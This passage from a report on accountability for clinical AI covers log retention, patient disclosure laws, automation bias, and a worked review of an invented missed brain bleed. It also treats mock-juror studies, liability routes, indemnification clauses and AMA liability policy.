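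Six months is too short a time to keep logs for many clinical uses. In breast screening, a cancer that the AI missed may not appear until a year or more later. If the hospital has deleted the log by then, nobody can determine whether the AI marked the spot or what the radiologist saw. A suitable retention period for a screening system should last at least until the next round of screening.

The EU has postponed these duties and may still reduce the companies' share of them. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit certain duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, because other product law protects people equally well. The Commission can do this for medical devices, but it cannot limit hospitals' duties under Article 26. Hospitals could therefore still have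 to keep logs under the AI Act while device law determines what the software must log.

A separate proposal from December 2025 goes further and would exempt AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, though the Commission could bring some back later, according to Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects the revision of device law to be the main forum for settling how the two sets of rules fit together. Whatever legislators decide, a hospital that buys a system now would be wise to specify the log's contents and retention period in the contract.

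### Disclosure and review in Texas and California

American state laws have mainly required that patients be told about AI and that a professional review its work. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations if they stay within the scope of their licence and no other law forbids the use. They must tell patients that they use AI and review all records created with it according to the Texas Medical Board's standards. Courts can impose penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one. A practitioner who breaks the law three or more times can lose their licence.

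The law does not specify how doctors should tell patients that they use AI, according to Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*. TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules* notes that a second Texas statute, House Bill 149, also requires disclosure. Since 1 January 2026, providers have had to disclose AI use clearly and conspicuously when they first provide care, with limited exceptions for emergencies, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*.

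California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers messages to patients rather than diagnoses. It requires a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human when a hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) explains that the rule does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

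That exemption assumes that the reviewer pays attention, but a reviewer affected by automation bias may not. If a nurse approves 40 drafts in five minutes, they still count as reviewed and the patients get no disclaimer. By contrast, UC San Diego Health chooses to tell patients when AI drafted part of a message, even though a named physician has reviewed and edited it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*

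For other uses of AI, the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) notes that the state's Medical Practice Act requires no specific notice to patients. An April draft of a newer law, AB 1979, would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on decision-support output, and that a professional exercised independent judgement when approving decisions based on it. The governor signed a milder version on 30 September 2026. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* summarises it as requiring reasonable steps to ensure that professionals can still exercise independent judgement when a decision-support system informs care.

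Changing the requirement from exercising judgement to retaining the ability to exercise it makes the law easier to satisfy. A hospital could cite an override button as evidence of compliance even if nobody has time to use it. Switch rates would be better evidence, because they would show whether clinicians reject wrong outputs in practice.

Telling patients that AI was used is respectful, since they may want to ask about it or seek a second opinion. But patients who are told only that AI was used don't know whether their doctor examined the output or simply accepted it, and a hospital can't measure automation bias from signed disclosure notices.

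### What medical boards and associations advise

The FSMB asks doctors to give reasons both when they follow an AI output and when they depart from it. Law360 quotes its view that failing to apply human judgement to any AI output violates a physician's professional duties. A brief reason in the record would help a doctor show that she had applied her judgement, which clicking a box marked "confirmed" would not show.

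The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA Task Force on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) includes documenting AI use in its definition of transparency. Its policy recommendations encourage doctors to tell patients about AI uses that could affect their care, but don't ask anyone to record how the AI affected a decision. Doctors may be reluctant to ask for more paperwork, and the task force also expects that doctors could bear most of the liability.

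### Whether recording reduces automation bias

There is very little direct evidence that documentation reduces automation bias. Gitau wants hospitals to require explicit, documented confirmation of an AI recommendation before it enters the medical record. The idea is reasonable, but he doesn't test it, and clinicians could learn to confirm recommendations as automatically as they accept them.

Some indirect evidence is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites Romeo and Conti (2025) to support the view that the most effective design tactics make people engage critically with outputs and verify them independently. The accountability experiment with students by Skitka and colleagues points the same way. Asking a clinician what she checked might therefore help her reconsider, especially if someone will discuss her answer with her. But forcing prompts have had mixed results in medicine.

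A proper trial would need many scans. Suppose that a hospital randomly assigns scans to two groups and asks for a written reason in only one, hoping to reduce how often wrong outputs change a correct first view from 30% of the time to 20%. It would need about 290 such outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In the example, they occur in 40 of every 1,000 scans, so each group needs about 7,250 scans. A department that reads 5,000 scans a year would need almost three years to reach the total of 14,500.

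Both groups would also have to record a view before seeing the output, since the researchers couldn't otherwise count how often clinicians changed their view. The trial would therefore measure the effect of giving reasons, but not the effect of committing to a view first. To get an answer sooner, several hospitals with the same system would have to pool their data, which would be difficult unless they agreed beforehand on what to record.

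## Reviewing an error and assigning responsibility for it

A hospital needs its records most when AI may have contributed to a patient's injury. Derek Angus of the University of Pittsburgh, quoted by Patient Safety Learning, expects cases where something seems to have gone wrong and "people will look around to blame someone". If reviewers ask their questions in a fixed order, they have to establish what happened before they decide who was at fault, so they are less likely to blame the clinician just because she acted last.

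In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) proposes a framework for governing clinical AI that includes investigating incidents, communicating with patients and offering redress. She distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. One review can supply facts for all four, though a court or medical board will apply its own standards.

### A missed bleed

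In an invented case, a 70-year-old woman falls at home and arrives at hospital confused. She moves her head during the CT scan, which blurs the images. The hospital's software, which marks suspected bleeding in the brain, displays "no bleed detected". The radiologist reports no bleed, and the emergency doctor sends the woman home. She collapses that night, a second scan shows a large bleed, and she never speaks again.

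The company had left blurred scans out of its tests, so nobody knew how well the software read them. It disclosed this on page 43 of the manual but not on the screen. Three months earlier, the hospital had cut the time allowed for reading a head scan from eight minutes to five because managers expected the software to speed up the work.

The hospital has an interest in what a review finds, so at least one reviewer should come from outside. The reviewers could work through six steps:

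1. Reconstruct the sequence of events.
2. Establish whether the AI output changed the decision.
3. List what each party had a duty to do.
4. Ask which duties each party breached, and whether keeping them would have prevented the harm.
5. Look for excuses.
6. Decide on apology, repair, retraining or sanction.

### From the logs to the decision

The logs show most of the sequence of events. The output appeared at 21:14. The radiologist opened the scan at 21:16 and signed her report at 21:20. It was her 41st scan of the shift. The radiographer who took the images had ticked a box noting that the patient moved. *AI liability*, in Becker's Hospital Review, points out that nobody can determine causation without knowing which version of a model ran, what it displayed and how uncertain it was.

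If a log is missing, the reviewers should ask who was supposed to keep it. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, notes that courts may draw adverse inferences when a party fails to preserve or disclose information it controls. Reviewers can follow the same principle. A hospital that deleted the log early shouldn't be able to claim that the radiologist ignored a warning on her screen. But reviewers can't tell what a missing log contained, so its absence is a better reason to make the hospital pay than to conclude that it did something worse than fail to keep the log.

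It is harder to establish whether the output changed the decision. The department shows radiologists the AI's output from the start, so there is no record of what the radiologist thought before seeing it. She remembers a faint bright line at the edge of the brain, which she took for blur, partly because the software had found nothing. Her explanation is plausible, but she gave it after learning about the bleed. She may instead have looked less carefully because nothing was marked, or she might have missed the bleed without any software.

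The reviewers know where the bleed is, which makes it look obvious. To correct for this, they send the scan to six radiologists elsewhere, mixed in with 20 ordinary scans and without the AI output. Four of the six report a bleed. A competent reader could therefore have seen it, but missing it isn't proof of carelessness. The reviewers conclude that the AI output probably influenced the radiologist, and record that they are not certain.

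### Duties, breaches and excuses

The list of duties should include only those that existed on the evening of the scan. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. Afterwards, reviewers can easily invent a rule that would have prevented this particular injury.

| Party | Duty | Kept? | Would keeping it have prevented the injury? |
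|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Test the software on blurred scans, or have it give no answer for them | No | Probably |
| Company | Show the limit where radiologists will see it | No, only in the manual | Probably |
| Hospital | Read the manual and tell staff about the limits | No | Probably |
| Hospital | Check that shorter reading times are safe | No | Possibly |
| Radiologist | Examine the images herself | Yes, in four minutes | Not applicable |
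| Radiologist | Report that the scan is blurred, or ask for another | No | Probably |

A breach that made no difference to the patient still needs correcting. If the hospital had also forgotten to renew the software's licence, for example, the lapse would be a reason to improve its administration but not a cause of the injury.

Reviewers can miss a cause if they test each breach separately. Suppose an on-screen warning alone would not have helped because the radiologist had no time to act on it, and more reading time alone would not have helped because she trusted the output. The company and the hospital could then each truthfully claim that its own precaution would have changed nothing, even though the two together would have saved the patient. Reviewers should therefore also ask what would have happened if everyone had met their duties.

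The company disclosed the limit, but that is a weak excuse because it had chosen which scans to leave out, could foresee that radiologists wouldn't read page 43, and could easily have displayed a warning. The managers' excuse is that they expected the software to save time, but they could have tested that by timing a few hundred scans before they changed the schedule.

The radiologist has a better excuse, because she didn't know the software was untested on blurred scans, and a repeat scan meant a phone call and a 40-minute wait while other patients queued. But she could see the blur, and noting it in her report would have taken a few seconds and alerted the emergency doctor. She is somewhat to blame for leaving it out. The company and the hospital are more to blame, because they made the mistake likely and had months to prevent it.

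### What should happen afterwards

The hospital should apologize to the family and tell them about the bleed on the first scan before the review finishes. It can explain later who was at fault. The company should also explain to them why its software displayed a reassuring message about images nobody had tested it on.

Repairs can start immediately. The hospital can tell its radiologists to disregard the software on blurred scans, and it can restore the eight minutes until it has tested the shorter time. The company can make the software detect blur and display "not assessed". The hospital should also have someone reread earlier blurred scans that the software marked clear, because other patients may have bleeds that nobody has found.

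Other hospitals need to know about the error too. In Britain, staff can report a faulty medical device to the regulator through the Yellow Card scheme. But many clinicians don't know that the scheme already covers devices that use AI, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, a summary of a national commission's findings.

Hospitals often choose retraining because it is cheap and looks like action. Retraining would suit a radiologist who didn't know how to read a blurred scan, but this radiologist already knew how. A conversation about reporting poor images would help her more than another course on AI. A sanction is appropriate for someone who knew about a serious risk and ignored it without good reason. Nothing known so far shows that anyone did this, but that would change if the company's emails revealed that a manager had kept the warning off the screen to help sales.

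### Changing one fact at a time

The same injury can call for quite different judgements. Each row of the table changes only one fact from the original case.

| Changed fact | Effect on the judgement |
|---|---|
| The screen displayed "image too blurred to assess" | The radiologist bears much more of the blame, and the company little |
| The company had falsely claimed that the software read blurred scans well | Most of the blame moves to the company |
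| The hospital still allowed eight minutes, and the evening was quiet | The radiologist loses most of her excuse, and the hospital is at fault only for not passing on the limit |
| She had warned managers in writing that five minutes was too short | She is less to blame, and the managers who ignored her are more so |
| She had recorded "no bleed" before the output appeared | The output probably did not cause the miss, though the company must still fix the software |
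| None of the six outside radiologists saw the bleed | Missing it was not careless, but she should still have reported the blur |
| The patient recovered fully | Everyone is as much to blame as before, but there is little to compensate |

The clinician's recorded first view does not completely rule out that the software contributed to the error, because she may have looked less carefully if she was counting on the software to check the scan after her.

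The radiologist, the managers and the company had no control over whether the bleed would stop by itself, so it's hard to see how the outcome could make their conduct better or worse. Many people will still disagree with the last row, because they blame a speeding driver who kills a child more than one who speeds down the same street and hits nobody. Philosophers call this problem moral luck. Hospitals should also review errors that did no harm, since these reveal the same faults and people are usually more willing to talk about them.

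### Why percentages suit compensation better than blame

The facts of an error do not determine a single set of percentages for dividing responsibility among the parties. This is true even when the percentages are needed to divide compensation and the shares must add up to the patient's loss.

Suppose the reviewers ask ten radiologists to read old, blurred scans that contain small bleeds, mixed with ordinary scans, and collect 100 readings under each of four conditions. The table shows the share of bleeds they miss.

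| | Five minutes | Eight minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Screen shows "no bleed detected" | 60% | 40% |
| Screen adds a warning about blur | 35% | 25% |

The company's warning would reduce the miss rate by 25 percentage points if reading times stayed short. The hospital's extra three minutes would reduce it by 20 points if the screen stayed the same. Both precautions together would reduce it by 35 points, not 45, because either one would catch some of the same bleeds. The reviewers would therefore credit the warning with 25 points if they counted it first, but only 15 if they counted it after the extra time.

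The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to settle such cases, which is to average over the possible orders:

company = (25 + 15) / 2 = 20 points

hospital = (20 + 10) / 2 = 15 points

If the company and the hospital had to pay £700,000 between them, the company would pay £400,000 and the hospital £300,000. Other rules are possible, but this one treats both parties alike and divides the whole sum. It assigns no share to the radiologist, whose hospital would normally cover her. It also doesn't settle whether the patient should receive full compensation, since fulfilling both duties would have prevented only 35 of every 60 misses.

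These shares are a poor guide to blame. If the company had deliberately hidden the limit, it would have behaved far worse, but its share would be the same because the warning would still have prevented the same number of misses. If the hospital had shortened reading times for one night because two radiologists were ill, its share would also stay the same, although it might have done nothing wrong. And if the reviewers discovered that the scanner's manufacturer was also at fault, the company's share would probably fall even though it had behaved no better.

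Reviewers can describe blame in words instead of percentages, stating what each party should have done, what it knew, how hard the precaution would have been and what excuse it had. A finding that "managers shortened reading times without testing the effect" gives an executive something to act on, unlike a finding that her hospital was 43% responsible.

### Sorting cases by how much the AI did

Another approach is to sort cases by how large a role AI has in a patient's care. Nature's *When physicians and AI work together, who is accountable?* (28 July 2026) proposes a staging system for this, meant to help identify who is responsible when care fails.

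*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) defines five levels of autonomy along similar lines. It classifies each task and action separately, so one product can be at several levels. The table's examples apply these levels to software for head scans.

| Level | What the AI may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Supply information | Display the patient's previous scan |
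| A1 | Advise | Display "no bleed detected" |
| A2 | Prepare an action that a person must approve | Draft an order for a repeat scan |
| A3 | Act within set limits without approval in each case | Move unmarked scans to the back of the queue |
| A4 | Manage care and adapt as it goes | Decide over several days when to scan a patient again |

The boundary between A2 and A3 matters most for assigning blame. At A2, somebody has to approve the action for each patient, and Liu and Liu require that approval to be explicit and informed. At A3, the software can act without that approval. If it had moved the woman's scan to the back of the queue and she had been harmed while waiting, the reviewers would have to look at the people who let it reorder the queue, not at a radiologist who had not yet seen the scan.

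Stages are much less useful for dividing responsibility within a level. The missed bleed is an A1 case in every row of the table of changed facts, but the judgement ranges from mostly the radiologist's fault to mostly the company's. A stage can therefore help reviewers list the duties, but they still have to find out who breached them and why. Liu and Liu want independent researchers to test whether different people would assign the same system to the same level.

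Some proposals give more weight to the type of AI. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* sets out four levels and holds that responsibility should be directly proportional to the physician's remaining control over the decision and inversely proportional to the AI's opacity. The principle is attractive, but the radiologist had less control because the time available was five minutes instead of eight, which has nothing to do with the type of software.

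*Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* considers software that confirms that a doctor has examined the whole upper gut. According to the article, if the software indicates a complete examination but the doctor has missed disease, responsibility is expected to stay with the doctor because such systems only assist. The same reasoning would make the radiologist entirely responsible for the missed bleed. But the article also distinguishes faulty algorithms from improper use, so the company could be responsible too, because it never tested its software on scans like hers.

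### How mock jurors judge a radiologist

People outside a hospital assign blame without a review procedure, and researchers have begun to measure what influences them. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported on 23 November that mock jurors judge radiologists more harshly when AI has contradicted them. The finding comes from an experiment that Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University published in *NEJM AI* in 2025.

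AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes a study of two groups, of 652 and 682 people. Each participant read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied whether AI had also examined the scan, whether it had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often it was wrong. The table shows how many sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case. Two of the figures come from AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog by a company that sells radiology AI software.

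| | No error rate given | Error rate given |
|---|---|---|
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% | 48.8% |

In the lung cancer case, 63.5% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the tumour, and 78.7% did when the AI had found it. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the difference comes from what participants knew about the AI.

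It is reasonable to blame a radiologist more for dismissing a correct mark, because the mark gave her a reason to look again. The effect of the error rates is harder to justify. When the AI had found the bleed, participants learned that half of its positive results were false. A positive result therefore still meant a 50% chance of a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look very carefully. The error rate shows that radiologists often have to reject the AI's marks, but it doesn't show that this radiologist examined the scan properly before rejecting this one.

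When the AI had missed the bleed, participants learned its false omission rate:

false omission rate = bleeds the AI missed / all scans it called clear

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that this reduced support for the patient from half to a third. This part of the experiment most resembles the missed-bleed case, and it shows how an average could mislead a jury there. Suppose the software calls 2,000 scans clear in a year and ten of them contain a bleed, a rate of 0.5%. If 100 of those scans are blurred and six of the blurred scans contain a bleed, the rate for blurred scans is 6%. Jurors who heard only the 0.5% might think the radiologist had good reason to trust the output and the company had made a reliable product. They would need the rate for blurred scans, which the company never measured.

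### One reading or two

In March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues published another experiment with mock jurors in *Nature Health*. The jurors considered the case of a patient with a suspected stroke, whose scan was meant to rule out bleeding, as AJMC explains. The AI correctly marked a bleed, but the radiologist missed it. Doctors then gave the patient t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and makes bleeding worse, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

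In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, some jurors read that a radiologist had looked at a scan once, after the AI had marked it, while others read that he had looked twice, before and after he received the AI's result. The first group was almost 50% more likely to side with the patient.

The radiologist missed the bleed both times, so the second reading did not help the patient. Jurors apparently gave him credit for taking care, which makes sense if blame depends on conduct. But a radiologist whose managers leave her no time for a second reading could face a harsher verdict because of their schedule. Bettelheim observes that it is uncertain whether doctors can find the time to double-check.

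### A pressure to follow the system

In the *Nature Health* experiment, the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, so the experiment can't show how jurors judge a radiologist who follows a wrong output. The *NEJM AI* experiment gives some indication, because in some versions of each case the AI also missed the problem. Participants sided with the patient less often in those versions than when the radiologist disagreed with a correct output. This puts pressure on radiologists to follow the AI if they want to avoid losing a lawsuit.

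This pressure would exist even if every jury were fair. Suppose a radiologist rejects 100 of the AI's marks, 90 of which are false. She spares 90 patients an unnecessary scan without their knowing it, and a jury will hear only about the other ten, who may have been harmed. A cautious radiologist might therefore order a further scan whenever the AI marks something. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

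Berz argues that legal responsibility should depend on whether an institution has validated a system and whether clinicians can understand its output, not on the system's statistical performance alone. Under this standard, a radiologist would not be negligent merely for disagreeing with software that is usually better than she is. Jurors would still need to hear what she looked at and why she rejected the software's mark.

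Mock jurors also decide after reading a short description, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Because the radiologist was the one on trial, the percentages don't show how jurors would divide responsibility among her, her hospital and the software company.

### How the public judges a hospital

*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, published in *npj Digital Public Health* in 2026, reports two experiments comparing reactions to hospitals after harm involving AI with reactions after harm involving only a human physician. Participants held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved, and said they would be more likely to complain and take legal action. They reacted less negatively to the hospital when the physician had collaborated interactively with the AI.

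The University of Cambridge, where Jungmin Choi and Yeun Joon Kim led the research, distinguishes active collaboration with the AI from simply relying on it. The public's reaction partly agrees with what a careful review would find, because a hospital should answer for its decision to introduce AI. But in a review, the hospital's responsibility would depend on whether it had tested the system and given staff time to question it. A hospital that did both might still face more complaints than one that used no AI and had worse results.

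Physicians still seem to get most of the blame. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that people consistently regarded physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They attributed this to physicians' apparent control over the technology. Healthcare in Europe's *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?* adds that the same researchers see a growing expectation that physicians will use AI to minimise errors, and fear that this expectation could worsen both errors and burnout. The finding about liability is compatible with the Cambridge results, since people can blame a hospital more when it uses AI and still blame the doctor most.

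The Cambridge results give hospitals a reason to involve clinicians properly, but also to make them look more involved than they are. A hospital could require every radiologist to type a comment to the AI before signing a report, and the public might find this reassuring even if nobody had time to look at the scan again. In the missed-bleed case, the file would have contained such a comment and a report signed after four minutes, and the reviewers would have had to decide which was better evidence of the radiologist's involvement.

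## How liability law, contracts and insurance shift the burden

A review like the one in the missed-bleed case can find the company and the hospital jointly at fault, but the hospital may still pay the whole bill. The law determines whom an injured patient can claim from. The contracts between the company and the hospital, and their insurance, then determine who bears the cost. A party that expects to pay for injuries has a financial reason to prevent them, so a good arrangement should reward the party best able to prevent automation bias when it does so.

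### Three routes to compensation

Suppose the family of the woman with the missed brain bleed seeks £700,000 in damages on her behalf. They could claim against the radiologist, the hospital or the software company, and they would have to prove different things in each case.

To win a negligence claim against the radiologist, the family must prove that she owed the patient a duty of care, which is obvious here, that she fell below the standard of a competent radiologist, and that this caused the injury. English courts generally find that a doctor met the standard if a responsible body of doctors would have supported what she did and their opinion is logical. Two of the six outside radiologists also missed the bleed, so her lawyers could argue that competent radiologists do miss it. They would find it harder to defend her failure to report the blur. To prove causation, the family must show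 a probability above 50% that a correct report would have spared the woman her injury. If prompt treatment would have given her a 45% chance of a good recovery, an English court would award nothing for the loss of that chance, though some American states would award partial compensation.

The hospital is liable for its employees' negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong, a rule called vicarious liability. It can also be liable for its own poor organisation, such as cutting the reading time without testing the effect. To make that claim, the family needs internal documents and someone who can explain what a well-run department would have done.

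Families usually sue the company under product liability law. In its strict form, this law requires the family to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone at the company was careless. This often doesn't make the case easier. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted by Medical Brief, says patients may struggle to get information about how an AI product works, to propose a reasonable alternative design, and to prove that the system caused the bad outcome.

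| Claim | What the patient must prove | Main difficulty when AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's negligence | Care below a competent standard, which caused the injury | Other competent clinicians might also have followed the output |
| Hospital's liability for its staff | An employee's negligence at work | The same, and some doctors are contractors rather than employees |
| Hospital's own negligence | Unsafe organisation, which caused the injury | The evidence is in the hospital's files |
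| Company's product liability | A defect, which caused the injury | The evidence is in the company's files, and the clinician made the final decision |

American patients face further obstacles, starting with courts that have often hesitated to treat software as a product. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, a maker of drugs or medical devices usually has to warn the doctor rather than the patient, so the company could argue that a warning on page 43 of the manual was enough. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When Clinical AI Causes Patient Harm* adds that federal law can block product claims if the FDA regulates the tool. This applies mainly to devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review, as the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* in 2008. Most AI devices reach the market by showing that they are similar to an existing one, and the court has generally let claims over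 such devices go ahead.

### Why the hospital or the clinician usually pays

A patient knows who treated her but may never have heard of the software company. Her lawyer knows how to prove that a radiologist misread a scan by having other radiologists look at it, but proving that a neural network is defective takes rarer experts and more money. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a slide deck for insured health professionals, lists factors that affect a patient's chances of redress, including how severe the harm was, how easily she can prove negligence and causation, and how attractive her case is to a lawyer. A patient with a modest injury and a technically difficult claim may therefore find no lawyer to take her case.

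The clinician's position at the end of the process also protects the company. Helen Smith, who led the 2023 paper on sharing responsibility with software companies, examined the law of England and Wales with Kit Fotheringham. They found that clinicians were vulnerable because of *novus actus interveniens*, the principle that a later independent act can break the chain of causation. If a court regards the radiologist's report as such an act, the company's mistake no longer counts as a legal cause of the injury. But a clinician influenced by automation bias isn't acting independently of the software's output, and the company can foresee that. A court that took the experiments seriously would have good reason to find that the company's mistake still counts as a legal cause.

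Requiring proof that each breach probably caused the injury can also defeat a claim when two parties were at fault. In the reviewers' experiment with old, blurred scans, radiologists missed 60% of bleeds with neither extra time nor a warning about blur, 40% with the time, 35% with the warning and 25% with both. Assume that anyone who catches a bleed in worse conditions would also catch it in better ones. The chance that a precaution would have prevented a particular miss is then

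(miss rate without it − miss rate with it) / miss rate without it

The extra time would have had a 20/60 (33%) chance of preventing the miss, and the warning a 25/60 (42%) chance. Both are below 50%, so the hospital and the company could each argue that its own failure probably made no difference. Together, the two precautions would have had a 35/60 (58%) chance of preventing the miss. Courts sometimes relax the test when several faults combine, but a family can't count on it.

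If the family wins against more than one party, courts in England and many other places let it collect the full sum from any of them, and that party must then recover the others' shares. This protects the family if a small software company goes bankrupt, but it shifts that risk to the hospital, which is easier to find and less likely to go out of business. In the NHS in England, a state-backed scheme pays for negligence by hospital employees, so the radiologist would probably pay nothing herself, though the professional regulator could still investigate her.

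Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says health care providers are the liable party in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Anderson describes a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI laboratories over who will be responsible for AI agents.

Making hospitals pay for their staff's mistakes encourages prevention fairly well, because the administrators who set the reading times also see what the claims cost. Suing only the clinician is a poor way to encourage it, since she can't change the display or the schedule, and it may even discourage her from using AI where it would help. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes an article by the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price and colleagues, who argued that liability law makes it safest for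 doctors to use AI only to confirm what they have already decided. A doctor who did this would rarely make a new mistake because of the AI, but she would also ignore it when it spotted something she had missed.

### The Alabama heart-screening case

A company can reduce its liability by stating in its licence that doctors make the medical decisions. The Alabama Supreme Court considered such a licence in 2023 in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (SC-2022-0847), a wrongful-death case involving a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left the final medical decisions to doctors.

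A software licence between a company and a clinic can matter to a patient who never signed it. The licence doesn't normally take away the patient's right to sue, but it can be evidence of what the company undertook to do. If the company agreed only to supply software, and the clinic kept the job of interpreting the results, a court can conclude that the company had no duty to make sure the patient's diagnosis was right.

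This reasoning suits a tool that leaves the doctor to interpret raw measurements much better than one that displays "no bleed detected", because the second gives an answer that the company can expect many doctors to accept. Smith quotes an IBM consultant who insisted that Watson, IBM's cancer system, "does not make decisions on what a doctor should do". She objects that such claims let a company get clinicians to use its product while implying that it has no responsibility for the results.

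A rule that gave such licence wording decisive weight would not reward prevention. Adding a sentence to a licence costs almost nothing, and it would protect the company equally well whether or not the company also paid for expensive tests of its software on blurred scans. Clinicians would get no extra time or information to make the decisions the licence assigned to them.

The decision binds only Alabama's courts, and a claim based on a misleading display might end differently. Martin Hilbert, a University of California professor who studies algorithms' role in society, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI systems are responsible for what those systems do. But he was describing AI in general, and medicine differs from many other uses because a licensed professional usually stands between the product and the patient.

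### How an indemnification clause moves the cost

In an indemnification clause, one party to a contract promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. The patient still receives her compensation, but a different party pays it. Suppose a court awards the woman's family £700,000 and, as in the earlier calculation, holds the company liable for £400,000 and the hospital for £300,000.

| What the contract provides | Company finally pays | Hospital finally pays |
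|---|---|---|
| Nothing about such claims | £400,000 | £300,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies the company against all claims from clinical use | £0 | £700,000 |
| Company indemnifies the hospital against all claims involving the software | £700,000 | £0 |
| Company owes the hospital no more than a year's licence fee of £50,000, and the family collects everything from the hospital | £50,000 | £650,000 |

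The last row involves no indemnity. The hospital could normally recover £400,000 from the company, but it agreed to a cap when it signed the contract. Some legal systems let courts refuse to enforce unreasonable terms between businesses, so the hospital could challenge the cap, but might not succeed.

These clauses also change whether safety work pays for the company. Suppose it could test its software on blurred scans and maintain a warning for £100,000 a year, and that this would prevent one such injury every two years among all its customers. The work would prevent £350,000 of harm a year, far more than it costs. With no clause, the company would save £200,000 a year in compensation, twice what it spends. If every customer indemnified it, it would save nothing, and with the cap it would save £25,000. In both of those cases the work would lose the company money, though it might still do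 it out of conscience or fear for its reputation or regulatory clearance.

Having the company pay for everything would create the opposite problem, because the hospital would have no financial reason to restore the eight minutes for each scan. A better clause would make each party responsible for what it controls. The company would cover claims that arise from its design, its testing and its failure to disclose limits, while the hospital would cover those that arise from staffing, local settings and use outside the instructions. Lawyers would still argue over mixed cases like the missed bleed, but both parties would have money at stake.

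NSO describes a buyer's market in which hospitals should bargain for indemnification, adequate insurance for the developer, information that helps them monitor the tool, and exemption from the disclaimers in the tool's terms of use. A large hospital group may get all this, but an 80-bed hospital will more likely have to decide whether to sign the standard contract. Cohen warns that such agreements can complicate a patient's lawsuit, because the parties may blame each other in court while a contract the patient hasn't seen determines who will pay.

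### The AMA's brief and policy

The AMA wants to change both the contracts and the law. Its brief of 29 October 2026 divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). As in its October framework, the AMA would tie accountability to knowledge of the risks and the ability to prevent harm, which is close to the test this report applies.

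In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, physicians ranked clear liability frameworks highest among the regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI. Of those surveyed, 81% used AI professionally, and 85% wanted to be consulted or directly involved when their organisation decides whether to adopt it.

The policy the AMA's House of Delegates adopted on 9 November goes further than the brief, and some parts of it would prevent automation bias better than others.

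According to NewsBreak, the AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, rather than the physician, to be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. This would give companies a strong reason to fix defects, but many automation-bias errors involve products that work as advertised. If a company truthfully discloses that its software misses 5% of bleeds, one missed bleed doesn't prove a defect, and the radiologist who relied on the software would still be the obvious person to sue. The proposal would help in such cases only if courts also treated a display that encourages users to accept its output uncritically as a defect.

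The AMA's policy would also make hospitals, insurers and technology vendors liable if they require the use of a particular product and it causes a harmful error. This is the policy's most useful part for preventing automation bias, because an organisation that requires a tool usually decides when its staff see the output and how long they have to check it, and could lower its own liability costs by improving both. However, a hospital might avoid liability by calling its software optional while expecting 60 scans a session, a pace that nobody could manage without it. Legislators would need to count a tool as required whenever staff can't realistically refuse to use it.

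The mock-jury experiments revealed pressure on physicians to agree with AI. Protecting physicians who decline to use a tool or follow its advice would ease that pressure. But if the protection covered every rejection, it would cover a doctor who dismissed a correct warning without looking at the scan as well as one who examined the scan carefully.

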